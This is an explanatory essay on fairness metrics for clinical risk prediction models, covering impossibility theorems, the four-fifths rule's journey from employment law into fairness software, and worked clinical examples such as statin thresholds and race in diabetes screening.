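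Predictive values and error rates cannot all be equal across the two groups. Chouldechova calculated that if the positive predictive value for Black defendants equaled the 59% observed for White defendants, and the false-positive rates also matched, the false-negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ a little, which a court could do by using a different cutoff for each group. Small differences in predictive value allowed a wide range of error rates.

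Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for risk scores that nobody has yet turned into a yes or a no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: the scores are well calibrated in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
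- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so

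(1 − p)x + py = p

which means that x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p). In a group with a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. In a group with a base rate of 20%, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, including the judgment of a doctor or a judge, so giving up algorithms would not remove the conflict. When base rates differ, demographic parity, meaning equal average scores across groups, is incompatible with calibration alone and with the two balance conditions together.

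Kleinberg and colleagues named medical testing as one of their three motivating domains, and illustrated the theorem with a disease that more women than men carry. Any test for carriers must then give estimates that are too high or too low for at least one sex, or give one sex higher average scores than the other among healthy people or among carriers. They didn't recommend which of these to accept, but suggested that where one kind of error is much worse than the other, it might make sense to seek calibration together with balance for the class that suffers the worse error. They left open the question of when this is achievable.

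### Older answers from educational testing

Most of these criteria are older than the computer science papers that made them popular. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, researchers began to ask whether ability tests were fair to Black applicants and students. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this history. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined fair use of a test as equal sensitivity in every group, 43 years before Hardt and colleagues named it equal opportunity. Linn described predictive parity that same year, and Petersen and Novick described equalized odds in 1976, but Linn, Petersen and Novick did not endorse the criteria they described. Darlington had already proved in 1971 that two of the definitions then in use conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated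 with group membership.

This history complicates the charge that medicine has borrowed its metrics from computer science, because computer scientists partly reinvented criteria that another field had studied for a decade and then largely stopped studying. One reason that field stopped was that nobody could say when one definition of fairness should take priority over another. Linn wrote in 1976 that "Values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. Looking back in 2001, Cole found that no statistic had emerged that could settle whether a test question was fair.

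Equalizing results by group also met political opposition. From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked each person's test score only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming, which Congress banned in 1991. Group-specific thresholds like those Hardt and colleagues calculated closely resemble race-norming.

The testing researchers also disagreed about whether fairness is a property of a test or of the way people use it. Cleary, who worked for a company that sold tests to many institutions, treated bias as a property of the test. Thorndike argued for judging its use, because the same scores can inform different decisions. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that later work on machine learning had mostly left this question out.

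### A loan, a bail decision and a clinical decision

Thorndike's view seems right for most fairness metrics, because the same rate can count different events. In lending, a false positive is an applicant who gets a loan and fails to repay it. At a bail hearing, it is a defendant the judge keeps in jail who would not have reoffended. Equal false-positive rates therefore protect defendants directly, while in lending they mostly constrain which borrowers the lender loses money on.

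*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. This is a sensible starting point, but the clinical cases need more detail. If the second look is a biopsy rather than a blood test, for example, false positives matter too.

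Scarcity also changes the problem. An employer with one vacancy can hire one applicant only by rejecting the others, so it is natural to ask whether each group gets its share. A doctor can prescribe a statin to one patient without denying it to another, but cannot do the same with the last intensive-care bed. A hospital may need different metrics for these two decisions even if it uses similar models for both.

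Differences between groups also need to be interpreted differently in medicine. A judge has good reason to suspect that a difference in arrest rates partly reflects policing. Matos and colleagues note that in medicine, some sensitive attributes may reflect biological differences that legitimately influence health, while other differences come from unequal living conditions or access to care. A patient whose risk is higher because of poverty still needs treatment for that risk.

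The table compares the loan in Hardt and colleagues' case study, the bail decision in Broward County and a doctor's decision to offer a test or treatment.

| | Loan | Bail decision | Clinical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a positive prediction | The applicant, who gets the loan, and the lender if the applicant repays | Not the defendant, who may stay in jail; possibly the public | The patient, if the disease is present and treatment helps; a healthy patient may suffer harm |
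| Whose interest the decision maker serves | The lender's own | The public's, within limits set by the defendant's rights | The patient's, and other patients' where they share resources |
| Whether places are scarce | Usually not; the lender can accept anyone it expects to be profitable | No fixed number of releases | Depends on the treatment: intensive-care beds are scarce, statins are not |
| What the label records | A debt at least 90 days overdue within 18 to 24 months | A new arrest within two years, not a new offense | A diagnosis, an event such as death, or a stand-in such as cost; often only for people who reached care |
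| Whether group differences in the outcome may be biological or social facts relevant to care | Not biological; may reflect differences in income and wealth | May reflect social conditions, or differences in whom the police catch | Yes, both; either kind can change what care a patient needs |
| Who sets the threshold | The lender, from the cost of a default | The vendor sets the risk bands; the judge decides what to do with them | Professional societies, the clinic, or the doctor and patient together |

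## How the metrics reached medicine

A statistical rule written for hiring can end up in medicine without anyone deciding that it belongs there. Someone repeats the rule without its conditions, a researcher turns the shortened rule into a formula, a programmer adds the formula to a software package, and a user runs the package on patient data. Several of these people may work carefully and never see the missing conditions, whereas Ballantyne's trespasser is a single overconfident expert. The best-documented example is the four-fifths rule of US employment regulation, which became the fairness metric called disparate impact.

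### The four-fifths rule in employment law

The four-fifths rule began as a way for officials to choose which employers to investigate. Under 1978 federal guidelines, agencies compared each group's hiring rate with the highest group's rate. If the ratio was below four-fifths, they generally regarded this as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer had to justify its hiring test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies behind the guidelines, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year at the time.

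Watkins and colleagues traced the rule back to California in 1972 and found no official reason for choosing 80%. According to one account, some of the drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. They would have preferred a statistical test, but the staff enforcing the guidelines could not run one.

The federal regulation allowed exceptions. Officials could treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. They could overlook a larger gap if it was based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive had attracted an unusual set of applicants.

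Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe the three-step test that courts apply. Plaintiffs must first show, usually with statistics, that a hiring practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet the employer's needs. A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient at the first step. In 2021 a federal court decided that meeting the four-fifths rule was not enough to defend an employer.

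Judges usually give more weight to whether a gap could have arisen by chance, but deciding that also takes judgment. In a case against San Francisco, two experts disagreed mainly because one used Fisher's exact test and the other a chi-squared test. The parties also have to settle which population to use for comparison. To judge whether Brooklyn's fire stations hire too few women, a court might compare their staff with the people of Brooklyn or with those of the whole city. Some claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

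The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths test, while the other has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. Yet for every 1,000 Black applicants, the gap is five jobs at the selective employer and 170 at the other. Many clinical models resemble the selective employer because they look for uncommon conditions and flag few patients.

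### What the formula left out

Watkins and colleagues compared the regulation with the disparate impact formula that Feldman and colleagues based on it, and showed which details had disappeared.

| In the regulation | In the formula |
|---|---|
| Agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact | A ratio of 0.8 or lower is disparate impact |
| The decision concerns employment, such as hiring or promotion | The decision can be any yes or no |
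| Officials compare every race, sex and ethnic group | There are only two groups |
| The comparison is with the group that has the highest rate | The comparison is with the majority group |
| Exceptions cover small numbers and unusual sets of applicants | There are no exceptions |

These changes can alter the result. Suppose a hospital's diabetes program accepts 50% of patients from the majority group and 70% from a minority. The formula divides 70 by 50 and gives 1.4, so the program passes. An official following the regulation would compare each group's rate with the higher one, find that the majority's is only 71% of it, and have grounds to ask why the majority's rate is lower.

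Merging groups can also hide a disparity. If the program accepts 60% of the majority, 58% of 500 patients in one minority and 30% of 100 patients in another, the two minorities have a combined acceptance rate of 53%. The formula gives 0.89, although the program accepts patients in the smaller minority only half as often as those in the majority.

The regulation also assumes that applicants want the job. Patients may not want to be flagged, so somebody has to decide whether the favorable outcome is being flagged or not being flagged. If a model flags 2% of one group and 4% of another, the ratio of the flagged shares is 0.5, which clearly fails, but the ratio of the unflagged shares for the same patients is 0.98, which easily passes.

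Feldman and colleagues were careful to say that they adopted the regulation's number only for notational convenience. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that it is hard to establish how much of the metric's later spread the Feldman paper caused.

### From formula to software

Fairness packages, such as the seven that Watkins and colleagues surveyed, gave the formula a much larger audience. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, described the 0.8 pass mark as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Another package, Aequitas, counted any disparity measure between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including comparisons of error rates. By that standard, a clinical model that misses 5 of every 100 ill men and 23 of every 100 ill women would pass, because it catches 95% of ill men and 77% of ill women, a ratio of 0.81.

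By February 2022, users had downloaded the four packages with public figures about 675,000 times. Microsoft's Fairlearn, which does not suggest a pass mark, accounted for 58% of those downloads, so the pass mark reached fewer users than the total number of downloads. Download counts also do not show how people used the software.

A court or agency calculates the ratio after an employer has made its decisions, to find out whether something went wrong. A developer can instead make the ratio a goal. Raghavan and Kim describe researchers who instruct an algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio does not fall below 0.8. They also describe companies that build a hiring tool, test it, remove the inputs that contribute to a gap, and repeat until the tool passes. Neither method requires anyone to understand why the groups differ. A clinical developer who removed inputs in this way might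 discard a kidney test whose results differ between groups, even if they differ because one group has more kidney disease.

Some models produce a score or a ranking rather than a yes or no. An employer may interview applicants in ranked order until someone accepts the job, or treat a score as one fact among many. Raghavan and Kim point out that a ratio calculated at an artificial cutoff then does not describe how the employer used the model. The same problem arises when a doctor and patient discuss the percentage from PREVENT before deciding what to do.

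Researchers still use the ratio widely. Narla (2026) calls it "a general convention across fairness research" in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Narla lists 0.8 as the conventional threshold for data on criminal justice, law school, education and health care, but says it is not a legal test in the fields studied. The health data come from a US survey of medical spending that is also included in IBM's AI Fairness 360, but Narla did not calculate the ratio for that survey.

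Narla's results for a lending dataset show that a good ratio can be misleading. One model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. After software adjusted the thresholds for each group, the ratio was 0.97. However, the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of this rise may come from a change in what the software optimized, but someone who saw only the ratio would have concluded that the adjustment had worked.

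### The metrics in medical research

The formula has reached medical research too. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in health-care algorithms, all published before December 2022. Three measured disparate impact. One of the three also used the disparate impact remover, a technique from the paper by Feldman and colleagues that alters the data to make groups more alike while preserving the order of members within each group.

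Demographic parity has also reached medicine. Matos and colleagues describe a study that used it to judge models predicting whether patients with glaucoma would need surgery within 12 months. The study used records of nearly 40,000 patients from seven US health systems. The gap between the sexes in predicted surgery was about 13 percentage points when the model excluded sensitive attributes and about 4 points when it included them. By this metric, the smaller gap is fairer even if men and women need surgery at different rates.

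To find out where such metrics come from, Matos and colleagues classified 20 of the 42 papers in their review as AI research, 14 as biomedical research and eight as applied ethics. The papers contained 63 metrics, 19 of which had an explicit definition for health care.

| What the metric compares between groups or individuals | Metrics | Defined for health care |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone, without the true outcome (such as demographic parity) | 15 | 3 |
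| How well the model ranks patients (such as AUROC) | 12 | 5 |
| Calibration | 5 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of the predicted risks | 5 | 0 |
| One or two rates from the confusion table (such as equal opportunity) | 18 | 6 |
| Summaries of the whole confusion table (such as the share of correct predictions) | 7 | 3 |
| Clinical utility, meaning the balance of benefit and harm from acting on the model | 1 | 1 |
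| Total | 63 | 19 |

These counts support the claim that clinical researchers draw heavily on other fields, but fewer than half of the papers came from AI research. The counts also depend on how the reviewers searched. They found only 19 of the 42 papers through database searches and the other 23 by following citations backward, which tends to lead to the paper where an idea first appeared. Each metric counts once, however often people use it.

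Whether a metric was defined for health care is a poor guide to whether it suits patients. Only one of the five calibration metrics was defined for health care, although a doctor who discusses a predicted risk with a patient needs that risk to be well calibrated. Medical researchers devised the equity-scaled AUROC, but Matos and colleagues advise against using it until it has been validated. They are more concerned that only one of the 63 metrics measures clinical utility, and that researchers have not tested many of the others on medical data.

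### What clinical studies report

Fairness metrics can mislead doctors only if people use them. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked how often highly cited papers used them. In November 2023 they selected 23 papers on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, based on citation counts and the standing of the journals. They expected more fairness metrics in the COVID-19 papers, because that research began when the metrics were already well established. None of the 45 papers evaluated a fairness metric.

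This finding depends on what counts as a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues found it "somewhat common" for papers to compare a model's performance between groups, for example its AUROC in men and in women. Matos and colleagues count that comparison as a fairness metric and recommend it, as long as researchers also compare calibration, but Gadhoumi and colleagues regard AUROC and sensitivity as general measures that do not robustly capture fairness. The 45 papers rarely discussed what a gap between groups would mean for fairness.

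Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about best practice. Of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity, 18 drew more than half of their participants from one group. But having one large group does not always prevent a comparison. In one study of over 9 million patient records, more than 85% of people were White or had no recorded ethnicity, but the rest may still have included hundreds of thousands of patients. For a study of that size, uncertainty about what to compare seems a better explanation than a lack of diverse data.

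Studies that set out to reduce bias use fairness metrics, but their choice of metric is often weak. All 35 studies reviewed by Gadhoumi and colleagues compared groups. Sixteen compared some version of accuracy, nine compared the share of each group that the model flagged, and eight compared calibration. Matos and colleagues advise against comparing overall accuracy, partly because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally serious.

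In 30 of the 35 studies, the researchers reported that their method reduced bias. They shared no standard for success, and none reported asking patients or other stakeholders how large a reduction would matter clinically. None tested the method in a working clinic. Developers often design these methods to improve a particular metric, so a better score on that metric is weak evidence that patients are better off.

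These reviews do not suggest that borrowed metrics have taken over clinical prediction. If a hospital had adopted a model from one of the 45 papers, its more immediate problem would usually have been that nobody had asked whether any gaps between groups were unfair, rather than that a verdict on fairness had misled it. The charge of trespassing better fits the smaller body of research that does use fairness metrics, where authors often give no clinical reason for their choice of metric.

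The evidence on this point is limited because Rountree and colleagues covered only two diseases and papers published up to 2023. Researchers have also tested commercial models. Matos and colleagues describe a study of one from Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. The researchers divided the model's AUROC for each group by its AUROC for a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups but 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity.

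### What guidelines and laws ask of developers

Developers have faced more pressure to address fairness since Rountree and colleagues did their search. Developers who follow the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 update of recommendations from 2015, describe any steps they took to address fairness and their reasons. Two other sets of recommendations, FUTURE-AI on trustworthy AI in health care and STANDING Together on the diversity of health data, also cover fairness. Matos and colleagues write that all three do so "with caution and minimal specificity", which they attribute to researchers' poor understanding of the metrics.

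A developer can therefore follow the guideline with almost any metric. This lets a team choose one that suits the disease, but a team in a hurry can also use whatever metric and pass mark its software offers. Naming one official metric might not help much. The four-fifths rule was official and had carefully stated exceptions, but many of the people who borrowed it left the exceptions out.

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programs. Under a 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, covered hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule does not specify a fairness metric, and a hospital could list these inputs without ever comparing a model's errors between groups.

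The four-fifths rule cannot fill this gap. Watkins and colleagues note that the Justice Department's manual on discrimination in federally funded programs cautioned that not every disparity suits the rule, even in employment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the commission's decades-old guidelines had gone to the White House for review. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Any fairness package that keeps the 0.8 pass mark therefore uses a threshold that the EEOC has voted to drop. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

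The European Union's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The developer must then examine the model's data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The act does not name a fairness metric. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

Matos and colleagues think that a metric called conditional statistical parity fits EU non-discrimination law. The metric requires a model to flag equal shares of each group among patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses. Before anyone can calculate it, someone with medical knowledge has to decide which differences between patients are legitimate.

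## When groups differ in disease risk

Some groups of patients have much more disease than others. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, studied 198,644 people admitted to Stanford's hospitals. Patients aged 75 to 89 died there almost seven times as often as patients aged 30 to 44. An accurate model of hospital deaths will flag a larger share of the older patients and so fail demographic parity by a wide margin, but few people would call it unfair for that reason. A similar gap between Black and White patients looks much more suspicious, although an accurate model can produce that gap in the same way, when death rates differ between the groups.

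### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose a clinic has a perfectly calibrated model of the 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and treats everyone whose risk is above 7.5%, the threshold the 2018 US cholesterol guideline used for statins. *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz, 2021) explains that this threshold marks the risk above which treatment does more good than harm on average. By the formula given earlier, it implies that the benefit of a necessary treatment is about 12 times the harm of an unnecessary one.

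The clinic serves two groups of 1,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients in group A | Of whom will have a heart attack or stroke | Patients in group B | Of whom will have a heart attack or stroke | Treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 400 | 8 | No |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 300 | 30 | Yes |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 300 | 90 | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 128 | |

The numbers are invented. Because each patient's risk is 2%, 10% or 30%, the 2026 guideline's lower thresholds of 3% and 5% would select the same people as 7.5% does.

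The clinic treats 300 patients in group A and 600 in group B. The next table compares the groups on four fairness metrics and gives the smallest change in treatment for one group alone that would close each gap.

| Number compared | Group A | Group B | Change in group A | Change in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share treated (demographic parity) | 30% | 60% | Treat 300 more patients, at 2% risk | Stop treating 300 patients at 10% risk |
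| Sensitivity (equal opportunity) | 78% | 94% | Treat 500 more patients, at 2% risk | Stop treating 200 patients at 10% risk |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 55% | Treat about 270 more patients, at 2% risk | Stop treating about 275 patients at 10% risk |
| Positive predictive value (predictive parity) | 17% | 20% | Stop treating 100 patients at 10% risk | Treat about 136 more patients, at 2% risk |

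The model fails all four comparisons, yet the clinic treats patients with the same risk the same way, regardless of group. Sensitivity differs because the groups have different mixes of patients. Group A has many people at 2% risk, and although each is unlikely to have a heart attack or stroke, together they account for 14 of the group's 64 cases. In group B, patients at 2% risk account for only 8 of 128 cases.

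Suppose the clinic decides to equalize sensitivity anyway. It could treat 500 more patients in group A, all at 2% risk. Ten of them will have a heart attack or stroke, so the clinic would treat 49 people unnecessarily for each one who needs it, but its threshold allows only about 12. Or it could withhold treatment from 200 patients in group B at 10% risk, 20 of whom will have a heart attack or stroke. This is leveling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. By the clinic's own threshold, each change is bad for the patients it affects, and neither helps the other group.

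Closing one gap can also open another. Treating the 500 extra patients would lower group A's positive predictive value to 7.5% and raise its false-positive rate to 79%, compared with 55% in group B. Chouldechova proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ, as they do here (6.4% and 12.8%).

A model can be calibrated within each group even when the groups differ in risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, one in ten has a heart attack or stroke in both group A and group B, so a doctor can read the number the same way for either group. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A crude model that gave everyone in group A the group's average risk of 6.4%, and everyone in group B 12.8%, would also be calibrated within each group. The clinic would then treat everyone in group B and no one in group A, not even the 100 patients in group A whose risk is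 really 30%.

A gap in sensitivity can still be a useful sign that the clinic needs better information about group A. Suppose a new blood test showed that 100 of the 700 patients at 2% risk actually had a risk of 11%, and the other 600 a risk of 0.5%. Treating those 100 would raise sensitivity in group A to 95%, with about eight unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Hardt and colleagues hoped that equal opportunity would similarly push lenders to invest in better data. The clinic would be mistaken to close the gap by moving the threshold without learning anything new about the patients.

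The example assumes that the model's risk estimates are correct. If doctors missed many heart attacks in group A, the clinic's records would undercount them, and a model could match the records perfectly while underestimating the group's risk. If the true risk of the 700 untreated patients were 8%, the clinic should be treating all of them.

### Training models to satisfy parity metrics

Developers can also build a parity metric into a model from the start. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested what happens when they do. Developers normally train a model by adjusting it until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. In this experiment, the researchers made the model minimize

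prediction error + λ × violation of the fairness metric

where λ determines how much the second term counts. They tried ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10. For demographic parity, the violation was the difference between each group's predicted risks and those of all patients together. For equal opportunity, they compared only patients who had the outcome, and for equalized odds they compared patients with the outcome and patients without it separately. They used the predicted risks themselves, so the results do not depend on a threshold.

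The researchers used the Stanford records, insurance claims covering about 8 million hospital patients, and the records of 26,170 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital. The models predicted death, a long stay or readmission within 30 days, depending on the database. The researchers compared patients by age, by sex and, where the data allowed, by race and ethnicity, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

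Without any penalty, the models had the same pattern as the clinic's model in the example. They were well calibrated in each group, with small differences between groups, but clearly violated the parity metrics. They also ranked patients better in some groups than in others. The Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients.

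With few exceptions, a heavier penalty for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity made the model perform worse for every group, including the groups the metric was meant to protect. Calibration within groups generally worsened too. A doctor using such a model would get less accurate risk estimates for everyone in exchange for more similar errors across groups.

The penalties usually reduced the violation they targeted, but they sometimes made the model perform much worse. When the researchers penalized unequal predictions among readmitted patients of different ages, the model also moved much closer to demographic parity, and the measured gap fell from 0.041 to 0.001. However, AUROC fell substantially in every age group. Sometimes a penalty did not work as intended. With the heaviest equal opportunity penalty for sex, the gap in the Stanford readmission model grew from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

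Penalizing violations of demographic parity had more varied effects. Some models lost almost no performance, and performance improved for a few groups. The clearest gain was in the Stanford readmission model, whose AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 at one setting of λ. The original model had ranked patients least accurately in this group, so the gain would matter if it held up. But the researchers tested on a tenth of the Stanford patients, including only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted if the group's average rate applied. With so few readmissions, an improvement of 0.03 could easily be chance.

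These results are fairly strong evidence that enforcing parity during training often makes clinical models less accurate for everyone, because the pattern appeared across different databases and outcomes. They are weaker evidence about how much accuracy a careful developer would have to give up. Pfohl and colleagues point out that their penalty method could exaggerate the losses compared with methods that impose fairness as a strict constraint. The losses also grew with λ, so a developer who used a small penalty would lose less accuracy. AUROC is also only indirectly related to how many patients receive the right treatment.

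Pfohl and colleagues recommended using fairness metrics to audit a clinical model only when the auditors can relate the results to the effects of the care the model triggers.

### One intervention and two verdicts

Parity metrics also give conflicting results about whether a change to a model has helped. Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, compared several attempts to improve the fairness of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on 17,883 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the same Boston hospital, and tested it on 4,400 others, in which 494 patients died.

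One of the attempts was reweighting, which gives some patients' records more influence than others during training. Reweighting reduced the false-positive rate almost to zero for every ethnicity, gender and type of insurance, so the model would have looked fair to a researcher who checked only whether false alarms fell equally on all groups. But it missed more than half of the deaths in every ethnic group. Its sensitivity was between 15% and 45%, depending on the group, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other attempts.

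Accuracy did not reveal the problem because most patients survive. A model that predicted survival for all 4,400 patients would have been right 89% of the time. It would also have satisfied demographic parity and equalized odds exactly, since it would have flagged nobody in any group. Equality between groups is therefore not evidence that a model is useful to them.

The reweighted model's AUROC remained high, so it still ranked patients well. This suggests that its predicted risks had become too low and a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed deaths. Noman and colleagues judged every model at a 50% cutoff, and acknowledged that choosing one for a real hospital would require a clinically meaningful threshold or an explicit weighing of missed deaths against false alarms. Their results show that the verdict on a model depends on the metric, but they don't show which version would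 be best for patients.

They also tried their own method, retraining the last part of the model on a sample with equal numbers of patients from every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. For patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, the false-positive rate fell from about 31% to 23%, while sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher. On both measures together, this looks better than reweighting.

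Even after this change, the false-positive rate was 28% for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other" and 21% for White patients. In the test data, 17% of the "Other" group and 10% of White patients died. This resembles the two-group example, in which the sicker group had the higher false-positive rate although every predicted risk was correct. The model may also have overestimated the "Other" group's risk, which would be a fault. False-positive rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing predicted with observed deaths in each group could.

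An average for one group can also hide differences within it. The retrained model's sensitivity was 81% for Black patients overall, but 94% for Black women on Medicare and 40% for Black women in the "Other" insurance category. The 40% figure comes from only five deaths, of which the model caught two, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 77%. A hospital should collect more data before it concludes anything about these women.

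### Leaving race out of a diabetes model

Some developers try to make a model fair by withholding the sensitive attribute. This makes the model miscalibrated when groups differ in risk for reasons that the other inputs do not capture. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences for diabetes screening, using a national US health survey of about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018. They assumed that patients benefit from screening if their risk of having diabetes is above 1.5%.

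Their first model used only age and body mass index. It underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. For example, it would estimate a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 and recommend against screening, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. A 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5 would get an estimate of 1.9% and a recommendation to screen, although the true risk is 1.3%.

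Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. About 9% of White patients would undergo a screening they could expect to do more harm than good, counting burdens such as time off work. A second model that also used race and ethnicity did not make these systematic errors.

The second model still fails the parity metrics. At a risk threshold of 1.5%, it recommends screening for 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients. A clinic could equalize these shares by screening the 85% of each group at highest risk. The cutoff would then be about 1% for White patients and about 2.5% for Asian patients, so an Asian patient with a 2% risk would not be screened, while a White patient with a 1% risk would be.

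Equalizing sensitivity would have a similar effect. At the 1.5% threshold, the model misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Both figures become 0.7% if the clinic screens White patients at a risk of 0.9% or higher and Asian patients at 2.5% or higher. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that this policy harms people in both groups, because it screens some White patients who do not need it and denies screening to some Asian patients who do.

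The 14% figure makes the harm of leaving race out sound larger than it is. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up using the same survey, found that the two models would give the same recommendation to 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Most patients whose recommendation changes are near the threshold, where screening and not screening are almost equally good.

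To calculate the loss, they set the cost of screening at 1 unit and the benefit of detecting diabetes at 70. A patient with a 2% risk then gains 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4 units from being screened, while a patient with a 1.5% risk gains only 0.05. If a screening costs $100 in money and inconvenience, adding race and ethnicity to the model is worth about $8 per Asian patient on average, $1.60 per White patient and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic patient.

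These averages include many people who lose nothing and a few who lose a great deal. Suppose the 14% of Asian patients who miss screening have an average risk of about 2%. Then of every 1,000 Asian patients, 140 would miss screening, and about three of those 140 would have diabetes that a test could have found. A clinic can reasonably consider this loss small or serious, depending on how easily those three patients would be diagnosed later.

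There are also reasons to leave race out. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention that using it could encourage the belief that races differ inherently, and that many patients from minority groups already distrust the US health system. Coots and colleagues concluded that if such reasons are important in a particular case, the clinical benefit may be too small to justify using race. Replacing race with other information may not help much, since their race-blind model remained miscalibrated even when they gave it income, insurance status, family history of diabetes and several other inputs.

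A larger dataset gave similar results for Asian patients. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, a 2024 study of 477,558 patients, 94% of them White, also compared diabetes models with and without ethnicity. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian and Black patients and benefited Asian patients less. Even so, using a model benefited every ethnic group.

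Including race in a risk model matters more when care is scarce. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. When anyone above the usual threshold could have treatment or screening, between 95% and 98% of people got the same decision with or without race in the model. For every racial or ethnic group, the benefit of adding race was equivalent to at most 17 more people per 10,000 receiving care they need.

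The researchers then supposed that only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, which raises the threshold to 12%. The advantage of the model that included race grew to the equivalent of 80 people per 10,000 for Black people. At 12%, patients the model wrongly ranks below the cutoff are far above the risk at which statins become worthwhile, so the mistake harms them much more.

The researchers assumed that the models with race were accurate and created the race-free versions by averaging those models' predictions. Developers who build a race-free model from scratch, as PREVENT's did, can add inputs that partly make up for the missing information. The losses from a well-designed race-free model could therefore be smaller than these estimates.

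### When the difference in risk is itself unjust

A defender of parity metrics can reply that the two-group example leaves out why the groups' risks differ. Group B's patients may be at higher risk because of poverty, polluted neighborhoods or years of poor medical care. If so, treating everyone "by their own risk" means accepting the results of injustice as if they were natural. Pfohl and colleagues are sympathetic to part of this reply. They write that differences by race should be read mainly as the result of systemic and structural racism, whereas differences by sex may also have physiological causes. They also argue that fairness metrics don't account for the inequities that produced the data.

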